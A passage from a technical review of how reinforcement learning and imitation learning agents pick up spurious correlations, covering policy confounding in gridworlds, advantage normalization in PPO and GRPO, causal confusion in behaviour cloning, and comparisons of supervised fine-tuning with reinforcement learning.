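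Direct comparisons often favour reinforcement learning. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained PPO and behaviour-cloning agents to navigate simulated indoor scenes. The cloned agent did better on routes from its training set, but PPO did better on new routes in the same scenes, reaching the goal 96.75% of the time. Adding 2,000 expert routes per scene let the cloned agent nearly match PPO on a measure that rewards short paths, but it still reached the goal less often.

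Song proposes that PPO gains this advantage by combining pieces of earlier trajectories, most of them failures, into new routes, and doesn't attribute it to breaking false correlations. Song credits this recombination to temporal-difference learning, in which value estimates build on estimates for later states, as in DQN. However, the PPO formula in the paper uses the rewards observed over the rest of an episode, so it doesn't clearly support this explanation. The agents also learned from different data, since the cloned one saw only optimal routes. Song recommends giving supervised agents noisy and suboptimal routes too, which would help show how much of the gap comes from the data.

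*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a model that handles text and images. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. From a shared starting point of 11.5%, the success rate in the text version of the test rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with further supervised fine-tuning.

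This comes close to a test for shortcuts. In training, a model could ignore the stated rule and always count a king as 10, because both gave the same answer. Yet the rule never changed in training, so the reinforcement-learning agent couldn't have discovered the difference by acting, and its advantage must come at least partly from something else. More chances to revise an answer after feedback did help. With the same amount of computation, performance on the new rule improved by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt and 5.99 with ten. But reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule when it started from a model that supervised training had already overfitted.

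Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from the examples the model learns from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning to narrow the gap. If filtering can provide most of the advantage, acting matters less than the comparisons suggest.

### Where the views are compatible

Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. The evidence that policies are less affected by spurious correlations comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the same task, such as navigation. The arguments that policies are more affected come from comparing them with ordinary classifiers. A navigation policy trained with reinforcement learning could rely on fewer shortcuts than one trained by behavior cloning and still fail in ways that a bird classifier can't.

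The views also apply to different kinds of correlation. A coin that is always in the same place resembles a background that always matches the bird, because the learner can't change either. But varied behaviour can weaken correlations that come from the agent's own habits, so Suau and colleagues recommend more exploration and training on data from earlier policies. The agent's actions could therefore expose false correlations early in training, when its behaviour is varied, and create new ones later, when the policy has settled.

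What remains in dispute is how the balance works out in ordinary training, without deliberate interventions or extra exploration.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions on five points. No single paper covers all five, so some of these predictions extend the arguments above.

| | The problem is the same | Policies are worse off | Policies are better off |
|---|---|---|---|
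| Source of the correlation | The designers' choice of training levels | Also the policy's own habits, even in well-designed levels | Mainly data that the learner could not influence |
| Effect of acting | Little, because the same correlation is present wherever the agent goes | Narrows the training data and lets mistakes build up over many steps | Exposes false correlations through lost reward |
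| Feature that wins | The one that is easier to learn and more strongly correlated with reward | Also features that are reliable only on the policy's usual routes, and goals that the agent reaches more often than the intended one | The one that affects the reward, if the agent's actions can separate it from the others |
| Detection | Compare returns in levels that keep and break the correlation | Also move the agent off its usual routes, and distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence | Watch for lost reward when the agent explores during training |
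| Removal | Add counterexamples and give them more weight | Keep adding them as the policy changes, since greater skill alone may do harm | Let the agent interact more, and in more varied ways |

Researchers could test some of these predictions against each other by putting the coin at the end of 95 out of 100 levels and training two agents on them, one from rewards and one by copying an expert that always fetches the coin. If policies have the same problem as classifiers, the two agents should miss a moved coin about equally often. If acting exposes false correlations, the agent trained from rewards should miss it less often. If policies create correlations of their own, the reward-trained agent's performance away from its usual routes should first improve and then decline as its behaviour becomes more uniform, even while its training return stays high.

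## Correlations that the policy itself creates

A policy can create a spurious correlation by settling on a fixed route. Suau and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the left-hand entrance and must then cross the maze and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, so shorter routes are better. The agent observes its location at every step and can remember past observations, but it sees the signal only at the entrance.

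Early in training, the agent wanders and may pass through any cell after either signal, so it has to remember which colour it saw. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it can settle on an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the colour after its first move and still choose the correct goal every time.

This habit works only while the agent stays on the path it chose. Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still find the correct goal after slipping, but an agent that relies on its location goes to the wrong one.

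The agent's policy creates the link between location and colour, whereas in CoinRun the environment sets the coin's position. Other routes through the maze are just as short, and if the agent's routes for the two colours overlapped, its location would no longer reveal the signal. The slip takes the agent only to places it could have reached in the original maze, so the agent fails at out-of-trajectory generalization, which means acting well in states of the same environment that the trained policy doesn't normally visit.

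Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem, because the robot would never have encountered one in training.

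### Observing a location and being put there

The formal definition starts from a state representation Φ, which keeps some of the variables that describe a state and drops the rest. In the maze, an agent needs to keep the signal and its current location. Together they determine the reward and what can happen next, however the agent behaves. Suau and colleagues call such a representation Markov.

They also define a weaker condition. A representation is π-Markov if it predicts rewards and transitions correctly in the states that the policy π visits, even if it is wrong everywhere else. In the extreme case of a policy that always stays put, every step is the same, so the representation can drop all the variables. Once the maze agent has its two fixed paths, location alone is π-Markov from the first move onwards.

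A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch occurs in the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward when an agent that follows π finds itself in a state with the values Φ(s). On the right, somebody sets those values from outside, as in the brake-light example, so the state can be any state that shares them, including states that π never visits.

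Suppose Φ keeps only the location. Under the optimal policy, arriving at the green goal always earns +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If somebody puts the agent there, the reward can be +1 or −1, since the signal may have been purple. The reward distributions in these two cases differ, so the policy confounds the representation.

Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an agent following a policy needs fewer variables than the task requires in general. If the smaller representation gave the same predictions for observed and imposed values, it would be correct in every state, so the task would not require the dropped variables, which contradicts the assumption.

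The agent may also come to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If the starting point and every move are fixed, the number of steps taken so far determines where the agent is, so the agent can choose its actions from that number alone. This would explain how the Sonic agents reached their target reward while seeing only the scoreboard and its timer.

A lookup table with a separate entry for each state avoids the problem because it can't ignore a variable. A neural network is likely to treat two states alike if telling them apart no longer affects its results in training.

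### Three gridworlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds, including Frozen T-Maze and Key2Door. In Key2Door, the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, picks up a key there and takes it to a door at the right end. Its observations don't show whether it has the key, so it has to infer this from where it has been. In training, it always has the key by the time it is near the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.

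In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid with two rows and observes both its column and its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a barrier forces it into the bottom row. Nothing is hidden from the agent, which shows that policy confounding can occur even when the agent doesn't need memory.

The researchers compared PPO, an on-policy method, with DQN, an off-policy one, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In all three environments, PPO's return in the test version first rose with its training return. The test return then fell as the agent committed to one route, while the training return stayed high. DQN continued to do well in both versions long after it had found the optimal policy.

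Another test on PPO in the Frozen T-Maze supports the explanation that the policy had stopped using the signal. The researchers gave the network the same remembered observations twice, with the signal's colour switched the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, where the agent chooses a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered mainly at the entrance.

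This sequence has no close counterpart in the classifier experiments. The Waterbirds networks relied too much on the background but had still learned to recognize the bird. The maze agent learned to use the core feature at the decisive point, then stopped because its own behaviour had made the feature redundant. However, the test measured only the network's outputs. The earlier layers may still have encoded the feature, in which case retraining the last layer could have recovered it.

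The size of the replay buffer also mattered. In the icy maze, DQN did well with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, DQN's return declined after the initial exploration phase. A small buffer soon contains only data from the latest, very similar policies, so off-policy training loses its advantage. The other two environments gave similar results.

Random actions helped in some cases. DQN with the small buffer could still cope with the ice if it kept taking 10% of its actions at random instead of reducing that share to zero. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented its performance from declining in the icy maze. Noise also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

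### What the advantage function changes

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage function, which most policy-gradient methods use to make their updates less noisy, also counteracts policy confounding. The argument applies when the value network relies on a representation Φ that merges several states. The advantage then compares the return of one action in one state with the average over everything that Φ doesn't distinguish:

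A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Let p be the probability of this particular state and action, given Φ(s), and let Q̃ be the average action value of all the other state-action pairs that share Φ(s). The value V(Φ(s)) is then pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃. Substituting this gives Suau's theorem:

A(s, a) = (1 − p) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

The factor 1 − p shrinks the advantage of common pairs and leaves that of rare pairs almost unchanged. If the agent nearly always has the key when it moves right towards the door, each further example gets little weight, while a rare attempt without the key gets much more.

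Suau works this out for a new version of Key2Door, in which the corridor has locations 0 to 6 and the observation includes whether the agent has the key. Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. Suppose the policy picks the best action half the time and the representation keeps only the location. At location 6, next to the door, the agent has the key with probability 0.832, even though it is moving at random. The four possible combinations follow, with each share equal to half the probability of having or not having the key.

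| At location 6 | Share of cases | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, moves right | 41.6% | 1 | 0.305 |
| Key, moves left | 41.6% | 0.662 | −0.033 |
| No key, moves right | 8.4% | 0 | −0.695 |
| No key, moves left | 8.4% | 0.038 | −0.657 |

The average Q-value, weighted by these shares, is about 0.695. Moving right with the key therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305, and moving right without it has an advantage of 0 − 0.695 = −0.695. The theorem gives the same figure for the first case, where p is 0.416 and the other three pairs have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305.

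As the policy improves, the advantages differ much more in size. When the agent picks the best action 90% of the time, it has the key at location 6 in 99.9% of cases. The advantage of moving right is then 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, while the raw Q-values are still 1 and 0.

The same figures may explain why random actions didn't help PPO in the earlier version of Key2Door. If the agent can only go left or right, it still takes the best action 90% of the time when 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones. At that rate it almost never arrives at the door without the key, so the noise produces hardly any counterexamples. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a single random step may move the agent from one path to the other.

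### Why the effect needs limited data

With unlimited data, advantages and raw Q-values would lead to the same policy update. Subtracting the same number b from the value of every action in a state leaves the exact gradient unchanged, because

Σ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · b = b · ∇Σ π(a | s) = 0.

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the table too, when the agent doesn't have the key, moving left is better than moving right by 0.038, whether one compares Q-values or advantages.

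In practice, training estimates the gradient from small batches, and a batch may contain no visit to location 6 without the key. If the algorithm uses raw Q-values, it then reinforces every successful move right in the batch with a weight of 1. Because the network uses the same parameters for states with and without the key, this can also make it more likely to move right without the key, and nothing in the batch counteracts the change. With advantages, the weight is 0.305 at first and 0.006 later, so training soon barely reinforces the habit.

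When a batch does contain the rare mistake of moving right without the key, raw Q-values give that sample a weight of 0, so it has no direct effect on the policy, whereas advantages give it a weight close to −1.

Suau tested this in the three gridworlds with PPO and with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, again averaging over 10 seeds. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, but those trained on raw Q-values did badly in the test versions. REINFORCE gave similar results. When Suau changed the key variable or the signal, the policies trained on advantages responded more strongly than those trained on Q-values.

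During training in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q-values came to always take the top path after green and the bottom path after purple, while the agent trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes. The second agent's success in the test may therefore come partly from more varied data, and not only from the extra weight on rare samples, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

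Larger batches should help agents trained on raw Q-values, since they are more likely to include the rare cases. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

### What normalization undoes

PPO normally uses advantages, so Suau's theory has to explain why PPO failed in the 2024 experiments. Suau hypothesizes that normalizing the advantages was responsible, because it makes their typical size the same in every batch, however small they were before.

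Suppose a simplified batch contains only visits to location 6 with the key, and the agent moves right in 90% of them. The raw advantages are 0.006 for moving right and −0.044 for moving left, with an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.015 across the batch. Normalization changes the advantages to about 0.33 and −3. This increases the weight on moving right, the habitual action, more than fiftyfold, so training continues to reinforce a habit that the raw advantages would have barely affected.

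Normalization preserves the relative size of differences within a batch, so a rare mistake still stands out if the batch contains one. It also keeps these differences from shrinking from one batch to the next as the policy becomes more uniform. This matters most when the batches contain no counterexamples, which is also when the agent is most likely to form a habit.

Suau trained PPO agents on Key2Door with and without normalization, and those trained with normalization did badly in the test version. That supports the hypothesis, though it doesn't fully explain the 2024 failures. In the earlier Key2Door, the agent had to infer from its past locations whether it had the key, whereas the new observation includes this information. An agent could therefore have failed in the earlier version because it forgot where it had been, while in the new one it could fail by ignoring part of its current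 observation. Suau also used a higher learning rate for PPO and reduced the penalty for each step in the Frozen T-Maze from 0.1 to 0.01.

The theorem assumes that the estimate of Q comes at least partly from returns the agent actually obtained, so that it reflects the full state. If a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation, the formula no longer holds. Suau therefore claims that advantages can reduce policy confounding, not that they guarantee a policy based on the right features.

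### Whether GRPO has the same problem

GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, which suggests it could reinforce habits in the same way. The papers discussed here that examine its normalization studied other effects.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows that if a share r of the answers in a group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages depend only on r. They are √((1 − r)/r) for a correct answer and −√(r/(1 − r)) for a wrong one. When 99% of the answers are correct, the advantages are about 0.1 and −10. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, they would be 0.01 and −0.99.

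Rare failures therefore still get about a hundred times the weight of common successes, with or without the division. But the division makes the common successes lose weight more slowly. As r rises from 50% to 99%, their advantage falls by a factor of 10 with the division and 50 without it. GRPO thus keeps only part of the scaling that Suau considers helpful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) concludes that the division also gives extra weight to improvements on the easiest and hardest prompts.

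Extra weight on rare answers doesn't always help either. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that when a model gets a hard question right by luck, GRPO gives that answer a large advantage even though the reasoning behind it was poor. A language model's rare correct answer may therefore be a lucky guess, unlike the rare sample in Key2Door, which showed the agent which feature mattered.

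The closest result to Suau's comes from *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which studied models trained to predict uncertain outcomes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards pushed the models towards overconfident predictions, and the bias grew as the policy became more overconfident. Without the division, the estimates were approximately unbiased. The policy and its training signal affect each other here, but no spurious feature is involved. GRPO's normalization may also make policy confounding worse, but this inference hasn't been tested.

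### Evidence from larger environments

Both of Suau's papers use environments built to produce the effect. In Key2Door, for example, every training episode starts in the same place, so a settled policy can create a perfect correlation. Suau's 2025 paper draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions narrow exploration as a cause of policy confounding. Most of the evidence from larger environments comes from researchers who were studying something else.

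Suau and colleagues count Atari games among the early evidence. As *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains, the standard collection of these games was almost entirely deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore score well by repeating a memorized sequence of moves. An algorithm called the Brute was designed to do this. It followed the best sequence it had found so far and occasionally tried a random change. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

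The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at each time step. The Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123. This shows that deterministic games reward memorization, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary networks memorize, because the Brute's designers built it to exploit determinism. The algorithms were also both trained and scored with the noise, so the results don't show how a DQN trained without it would have performed with it.

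In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a trained DQN more directly. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns reward for filling in the lines of a grid by travelling along them. When they marked one line as already filled at the start, the agent had slightly less left to do, but its reward dropped by an order of magnitude. An agent that always takes the same route sees the same lines filled at each point along it, so it could have come to rely on that pattern. But the altered starting state could never occur in normal play, so the failure falls outside Suau and colleagues' definition of out-of-trajectory generalization.

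The largest set of results comes from simulated walking robots. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents on four types of robot. One agent controlled a robot for a while, and then a separately trained agent took over. They used only states from the first agent's most successful runs, so a competent policy could continue from there.

Most agents performed poorly after the handover. On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of the states they took over from other PPO agents. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, failure rates after a handover were at most about 10%. The researchers observed that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture and struggled when it took over a robot in a different posture.

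These results cast doubt on how much a replay buffer helps outside gridworlds. Two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, are off-policy and train from a replay buffer. On the humanoid, SAC agents still failed in 38.0% of the states they took over from other SAC agents, and TD3 agents failed in 60.5% of the states they took over from other TD3 agents. SAC also rewards agents for varied behaviour, but according to Lan and colleagues, its agents ended up with a small set of successful trajectories.

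More varied starting points did help. The failure rate of SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8% when some training episodes began from states the agent had visited earlier in training and now expected a low return from. Choosing earlier states without regard to expected return reduced it only to 19.7%. Starting from states visited by one other trained agent raised the failure rate from 38.0% to 55.7%, but using states from eight other agents lowered it to 11.4%.

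Suau and colleagues describe the robots' failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it. In the Frozen T-Maze, the researchers knew which feature the agent should have used and showed that the agent had stopped using it. Nobody has identified such a feature for the walking robots, which may instead have failed because they had little practice recovering from unfamiliar postures.

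*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found a similar narrowing in drone racing. Agents trained on a single track appear to find one successful sequence of states and actions and overfit to it. Adding a gate along the path such an agent already flew made it crash. The extra gate also changed what the agent observed, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the usual trajectory.

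Reinforcement learning can give an agent broader experience than supervised fine-tuning does. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared the two methods for robot arms that follow verbal instructions. In training, the reinforcement-learning agent moved through more of the workspace and held its gripper at a wider range of angles, while the supervised agent stayed close to the paths in its demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning agent also learned to recover from failed grasps. These findings are compatible with the gridworld results, in which PPO's performance off its usual routes improved before it declined.

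## Whether acting in the environment exposes a false correlation

One of the three views is that acting can show an agent that a correlation is false. Behaviour cloning is a useful comparison because a cloned policy learns only from recordings of an expert and doesn't act until after training.

### Why more information can make a cloned policy worse

In the brake-light example, de Haan and colleagues compare two cloned drivers with identical networks. One sees the road and the dashboard, including the brake light, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the driver with the covered dashboard does well on the road, because the other brakes only once the light is on. This error is called causal confusion, in which a policy treats something that accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. Its characteristic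 sign is that a policy performs worse when it has more information.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the symptom in five standard tasks: MountainCar (a simple control problem), Hopper (a simulated hopping robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained one set of policies on the usual observations and another on observations that also included the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies trained on the usual observations approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

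In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings, but it earned less reward when it played. This ordinary validation set didn't reveal the problem because its recordings also came from the expert and contained the same correlation.

A driving study by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, found the same pattern in a realistic video game. A cloned driver given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them. When driving, it had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38) and covered little more than half the distance. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since it would have made the held-out predictions worse.

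The proposed repair starts by training many policies at once. If an observation has n features and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A vector G of zeros and ones marks the features that a policy may use, and a single network learns all the policies:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its zero or one. During training, G changes at random, so the network learns to act with every selection of features.

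The agent then picks a G, runs the policy for that G for an episode and records the return. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the return, and the agent increasingly picks the features with high estimates. Because the regression scores each feature separately, the agent doesn't have to try every combination. Hopper has 14 features and therefore 16,384 combinations, but a few dozen episodes were enough to recover most of the lost reward. In both Hopper and MountainCar, the method kept the true causes and dropped the previous action.

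The method also improved the results in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it did as well as if the previous action had been hidden. Asking the expert about selected situations worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The method works best if each input represents one feature. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

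These results show that a small amount of acting can expose a false correlation, but the conditions were favourable. The network had already learned policies that ignored the previous action, so the agent only had to choose among them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would also have to learn the better policy.

### The copycat problem

A policy can easily learn to rely on the previous action because experts often do the same thing for a long time. Suppose a car records ten actions a second, and its driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds before setting off. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets 199 of 200 predictions right and misses only the moment of setting off, but if it were driving, the car would never move. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

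*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) uses the term more broadly for planners that extend a vehicle's past motion into the future. It argues that the usual tests miss the problem because a car's recorded future depends heavily on its recorded past. Its benchmark takes 3,888 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real traffic recordings, and adds other plausible endpoints, such as a left turn where the recorded car went straight. This gives 9,096 test cases, many with the same history. The tests are closed-loop, so the planner's own movements determine what it sees next.

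One study compared an imitation planner, which predicts six possible trajectories, with a combined planner that adds reinforcement learning to the features the imitation planner has learned. The combined planner is rewarded for progress towards the endpoint and penalized for collisions and leaving the road.

| Planner | Reaches recorded endpoints | Reaches endpoints in the extended benchmark | Collides or leaves the road in the extended benchmark |
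|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most probable trajectory | 51.0% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| Imitation, trajectory nearest the endpoint | not reported | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 49.6% | 49.1% |

The drop from 51.0% to 20.6% has a simpler explanation than copying. When the imitation planner follows its most probable trajectory, it ignores the endpoint. The extended benchmark has about 2.3 endpoints per scene, and such a planner can reach at most one of them. Its expected success rate is therefore about 51.0% / 2.3 ≈ 22%, even if it doesn't copy at all.

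The version that picks the trajectory nearest the endpoint is a fairer comparison, but it still generates its trajectories without knowing the endpoint. The combined planner receives the endpoint as an input, so its higher success rate may come from this extra information rather than from learning by acting. The combined planner also collided or left the road twice as often. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features reached only 4.1% of the endpoints after the same number of passes over the data.

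### Which correlations actions can break

Whether acting helps depends on where the correlation comes from. The diagram shows two cases, with arrows from causes to effects.

```
The correlation runs through the driver's behaviour:

  pedestrian ---> previous action ---> brake light
      |
      +---------> next action

The correlation is fixed when the level is generated:

  level generator ---> position of the coin ---> reward
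      |
      +--------------> position of the level's end
```

In the first case, the expert's recordings contain few moments with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, because the expert brakes almost at once. A driver that learns from rewards and waits for the brake light before braking would create many of these counterexamples to the shortcut, and lose reward in them. If it occasionally brakes at random in that situation, it avoids the crash, and the higher return makes braking more likely next time.

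In the second case, as in CoinRun, no behaviour can produce a counterexample. Consider one reward function that pays for touching the coin and another that pays for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is at the end of every training level, the two functions give the same reward in every state the agent can reach. So for every policy π,

E_π[G_coin] = E_π[G_end],

where G_coin and G_end are the returns under the two reward functions. The equation holds for a policy that moves at random as well as for a fully trained one, so more exploration only adds data on which the two functions agree.

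If the coin is elsewhere in a few levels, acting can help, but the agent may learn less from these exceptions than a classifier would, because a reward carries less information than a label. An agent that runs past the coin learns only that there is no reward at the end. It still has to come across the coin to learn what earns the reward.

Designers can also set up a correlation that an agent can undo. If every mug in a robot's training scenes stands on a red mat, the robot can lift a mug off the mat and see the two apart. But this affects what the robot learns only if it happens often enough during training. A policy that settles into a routine may stop producing such examples or, as in the Frozen T-Maze, create a new correlation.

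### What the direct comparisons measured

A comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning tests this argument only if the training data contain a false correlation that the agent's actions can break, and that correlation doesn't hold at test time. Most of the comparisons instead measure generalization, which can differ between the two methods for many other reasons.

In Song's navigation experiments, the PPO and cloned agents both started from scratch, trained in four indoor scenes and used the same policy network. PPO did better on new routes and in 14 new scenes, but Song didn't identify a spurious feature or change one to see how the agents responded. Unlike the cloned agent, PPO also received a reward at every step that included the progress it had made along the shortest path to the goal, calculated from a map of the scene. PPO failed completely without this part of the reward.

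One of Song's side experiments suggests that an agent can act in its environment and still fail to use a core feature. The PPO agent normally received the goal's position relative to itself, such as five metres north and ten metres east. When it was given the goal's absolute position instead, in a single room, its success rate fell by 40%, the same effect as removing the goal from the input. The agent could act and collect rewards in both versions, but it apparently couldn't use the goal in the second.

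Chu and colleagues tested other changes besides new card values in the text version of their arithmetic game. In a version that showed the cards as images, they trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. They also used a navigation task set in real cities. In one navigation test, the model had to answer with relative directions such as "left" after training on compass directions. In another, it had to navigate other cities after training in New York.

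| Change in the test | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, with cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of directions, with surroundings described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of directions, with surroundings shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
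| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The results for directions count individual steps. Reinforcement learning improved performance in every row and supervised fine-tuning reduced it, but these results again measure generalization. All the training cards were black, for example, so colour couldn't have helped the model predict the answer. The lower score on red cards shows that the model performed worse on cards with an unfamiliar appearance, not that it relied on a false cue.

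### A direct test for a shortcut

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) did test for a shortcut, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, it gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. During supervised fine-tuning, success with the new names typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

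The model could have failed because it no longer knew how to solve the puzzle, or because it ignored the new instructions. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments in which the prompt gave the new names but only the old ones worked. In the fake version of Sokoban, the models did almost as well as on the original task. They were still solving the puzzle but answering with the names they had learned in training. In the card game, one of the two models did the same.

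To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions, replacing the names of the four moves in each Sokoban example with random words that the prompt explained. Success with unfamiliar names then rose markedly, success in the fake environments collapsed, and performance on the original task stayed high. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore remove this shortcut without the model acting in the environment, once the training data contained examples that contradicted it.

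The rule never changed during training in the experiments by Chu and colleagues, so exposing a false correlation can't explain why reinforcement learning did better on new rules. Reinforcement learning may instead have preserved an ability the model already had. Lin and colleagues found that models followed changed instructions well early in supervised training but lost this ability as training went on. They cite earlier studies which found that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point. When Lin and colleagues kept supervised models closer to their starting points, performance on new instructions improved, but less than with varied prompts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes many comparisons for measuring whether training damages existing abilities rather than whether the model acquires new ones. It also points out that Chu and colleagues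 didn't train on long written-out reasoning.

Lin and colleagues report that supervised training with varied prompts and written-out reasoning matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on their tasks. But the reasoning examples came from a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on those tasks, so the supervised model may have inherited some of the benefits of acting. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* similarly notes that small models can reason better after supervised training on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning. The experiment with new names for the Sokoban moves doesn't rely on another model's answers, because its answers came from an ordinary search algorithm.

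### Learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning methods learn from recordings and never act during training. They can't collect counterexamples, but they may be able to combine parts of different recordings. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a world of five states. One recorded policy goes from state 2 to 3 to 5, and the other goes from state 1 to 3 to 4. No recording goes from state 2 to 4, but together the recordings contain every step of that route.

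A method that learns values, such as DQN, can work out the missing route. The second recording shows that state 3 leads to state 4, so state 3 gets a high value when 4 is the goal. The first shows that state 2 leads to state 3, so some of that value passes back to state 2. A supervised method that copies the actions that led to each goal has no example that starts in state 2 with 4 as its goal, and wouldn't get one however many recordings were made with the same two policies.

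Ghugare and colleagues tested two supervised methods in mazes where each recorded policy stayed in its own region, and both struggled to travel between regions. Ten times as much data hardly helped one of them, and neither did a larger network. Replacing some recorded goals with places that another recording reached after passing nearby raised success by a factor of up to 2.5. Because these tests used supervised methods, their claim that value learning can combine routes rests mainly on theory. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, also get competitive results without acting in the environment, by training a cloned policy to form similar representations of states that occur close together in time.

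Ghugare and colleagues liken the missing routes to the rare combinations in Waterbirds, but they point out that a good bird classifier should ignore the background, whereas a good navigation policy has to use both its current state and its goal. The recordings may let the policy ignore one of these. For example, if the recorded agents always went right when their goal was state 4, the policy can learn to go right whenever it is given that goal, whatever its current state.

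The two cases are more similar than this suggests, since a classifier that relies on the background also ignores a feature it needs, the bird. The practical difference is that researchers can safely teach a Waterbirds classifier to disregard the background. In navigation, the state and the goal are both core features, so removing either would make the policy worse.

Such shortcuts can also produce the right behaviour, so success on a new combination of state and goal is weak evidence that a policy has no shortcut. In a small experiment, Ghugare and colleagues trained a supervised policy ten times on the same recordings, with different random seeds, and tested it on a route that no recording contained. Three policies succeeded because they always went up from the starting state, whatever the goal. The other seven failed because they always went right when given the route's goal, whatever the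 state. The researchers confirmed this by changing the ignored input and checking that the policies' outputs stayed the same. When they altered the recordings so that the right move from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten policies failed.

### Shortcuts from fragmented robot data

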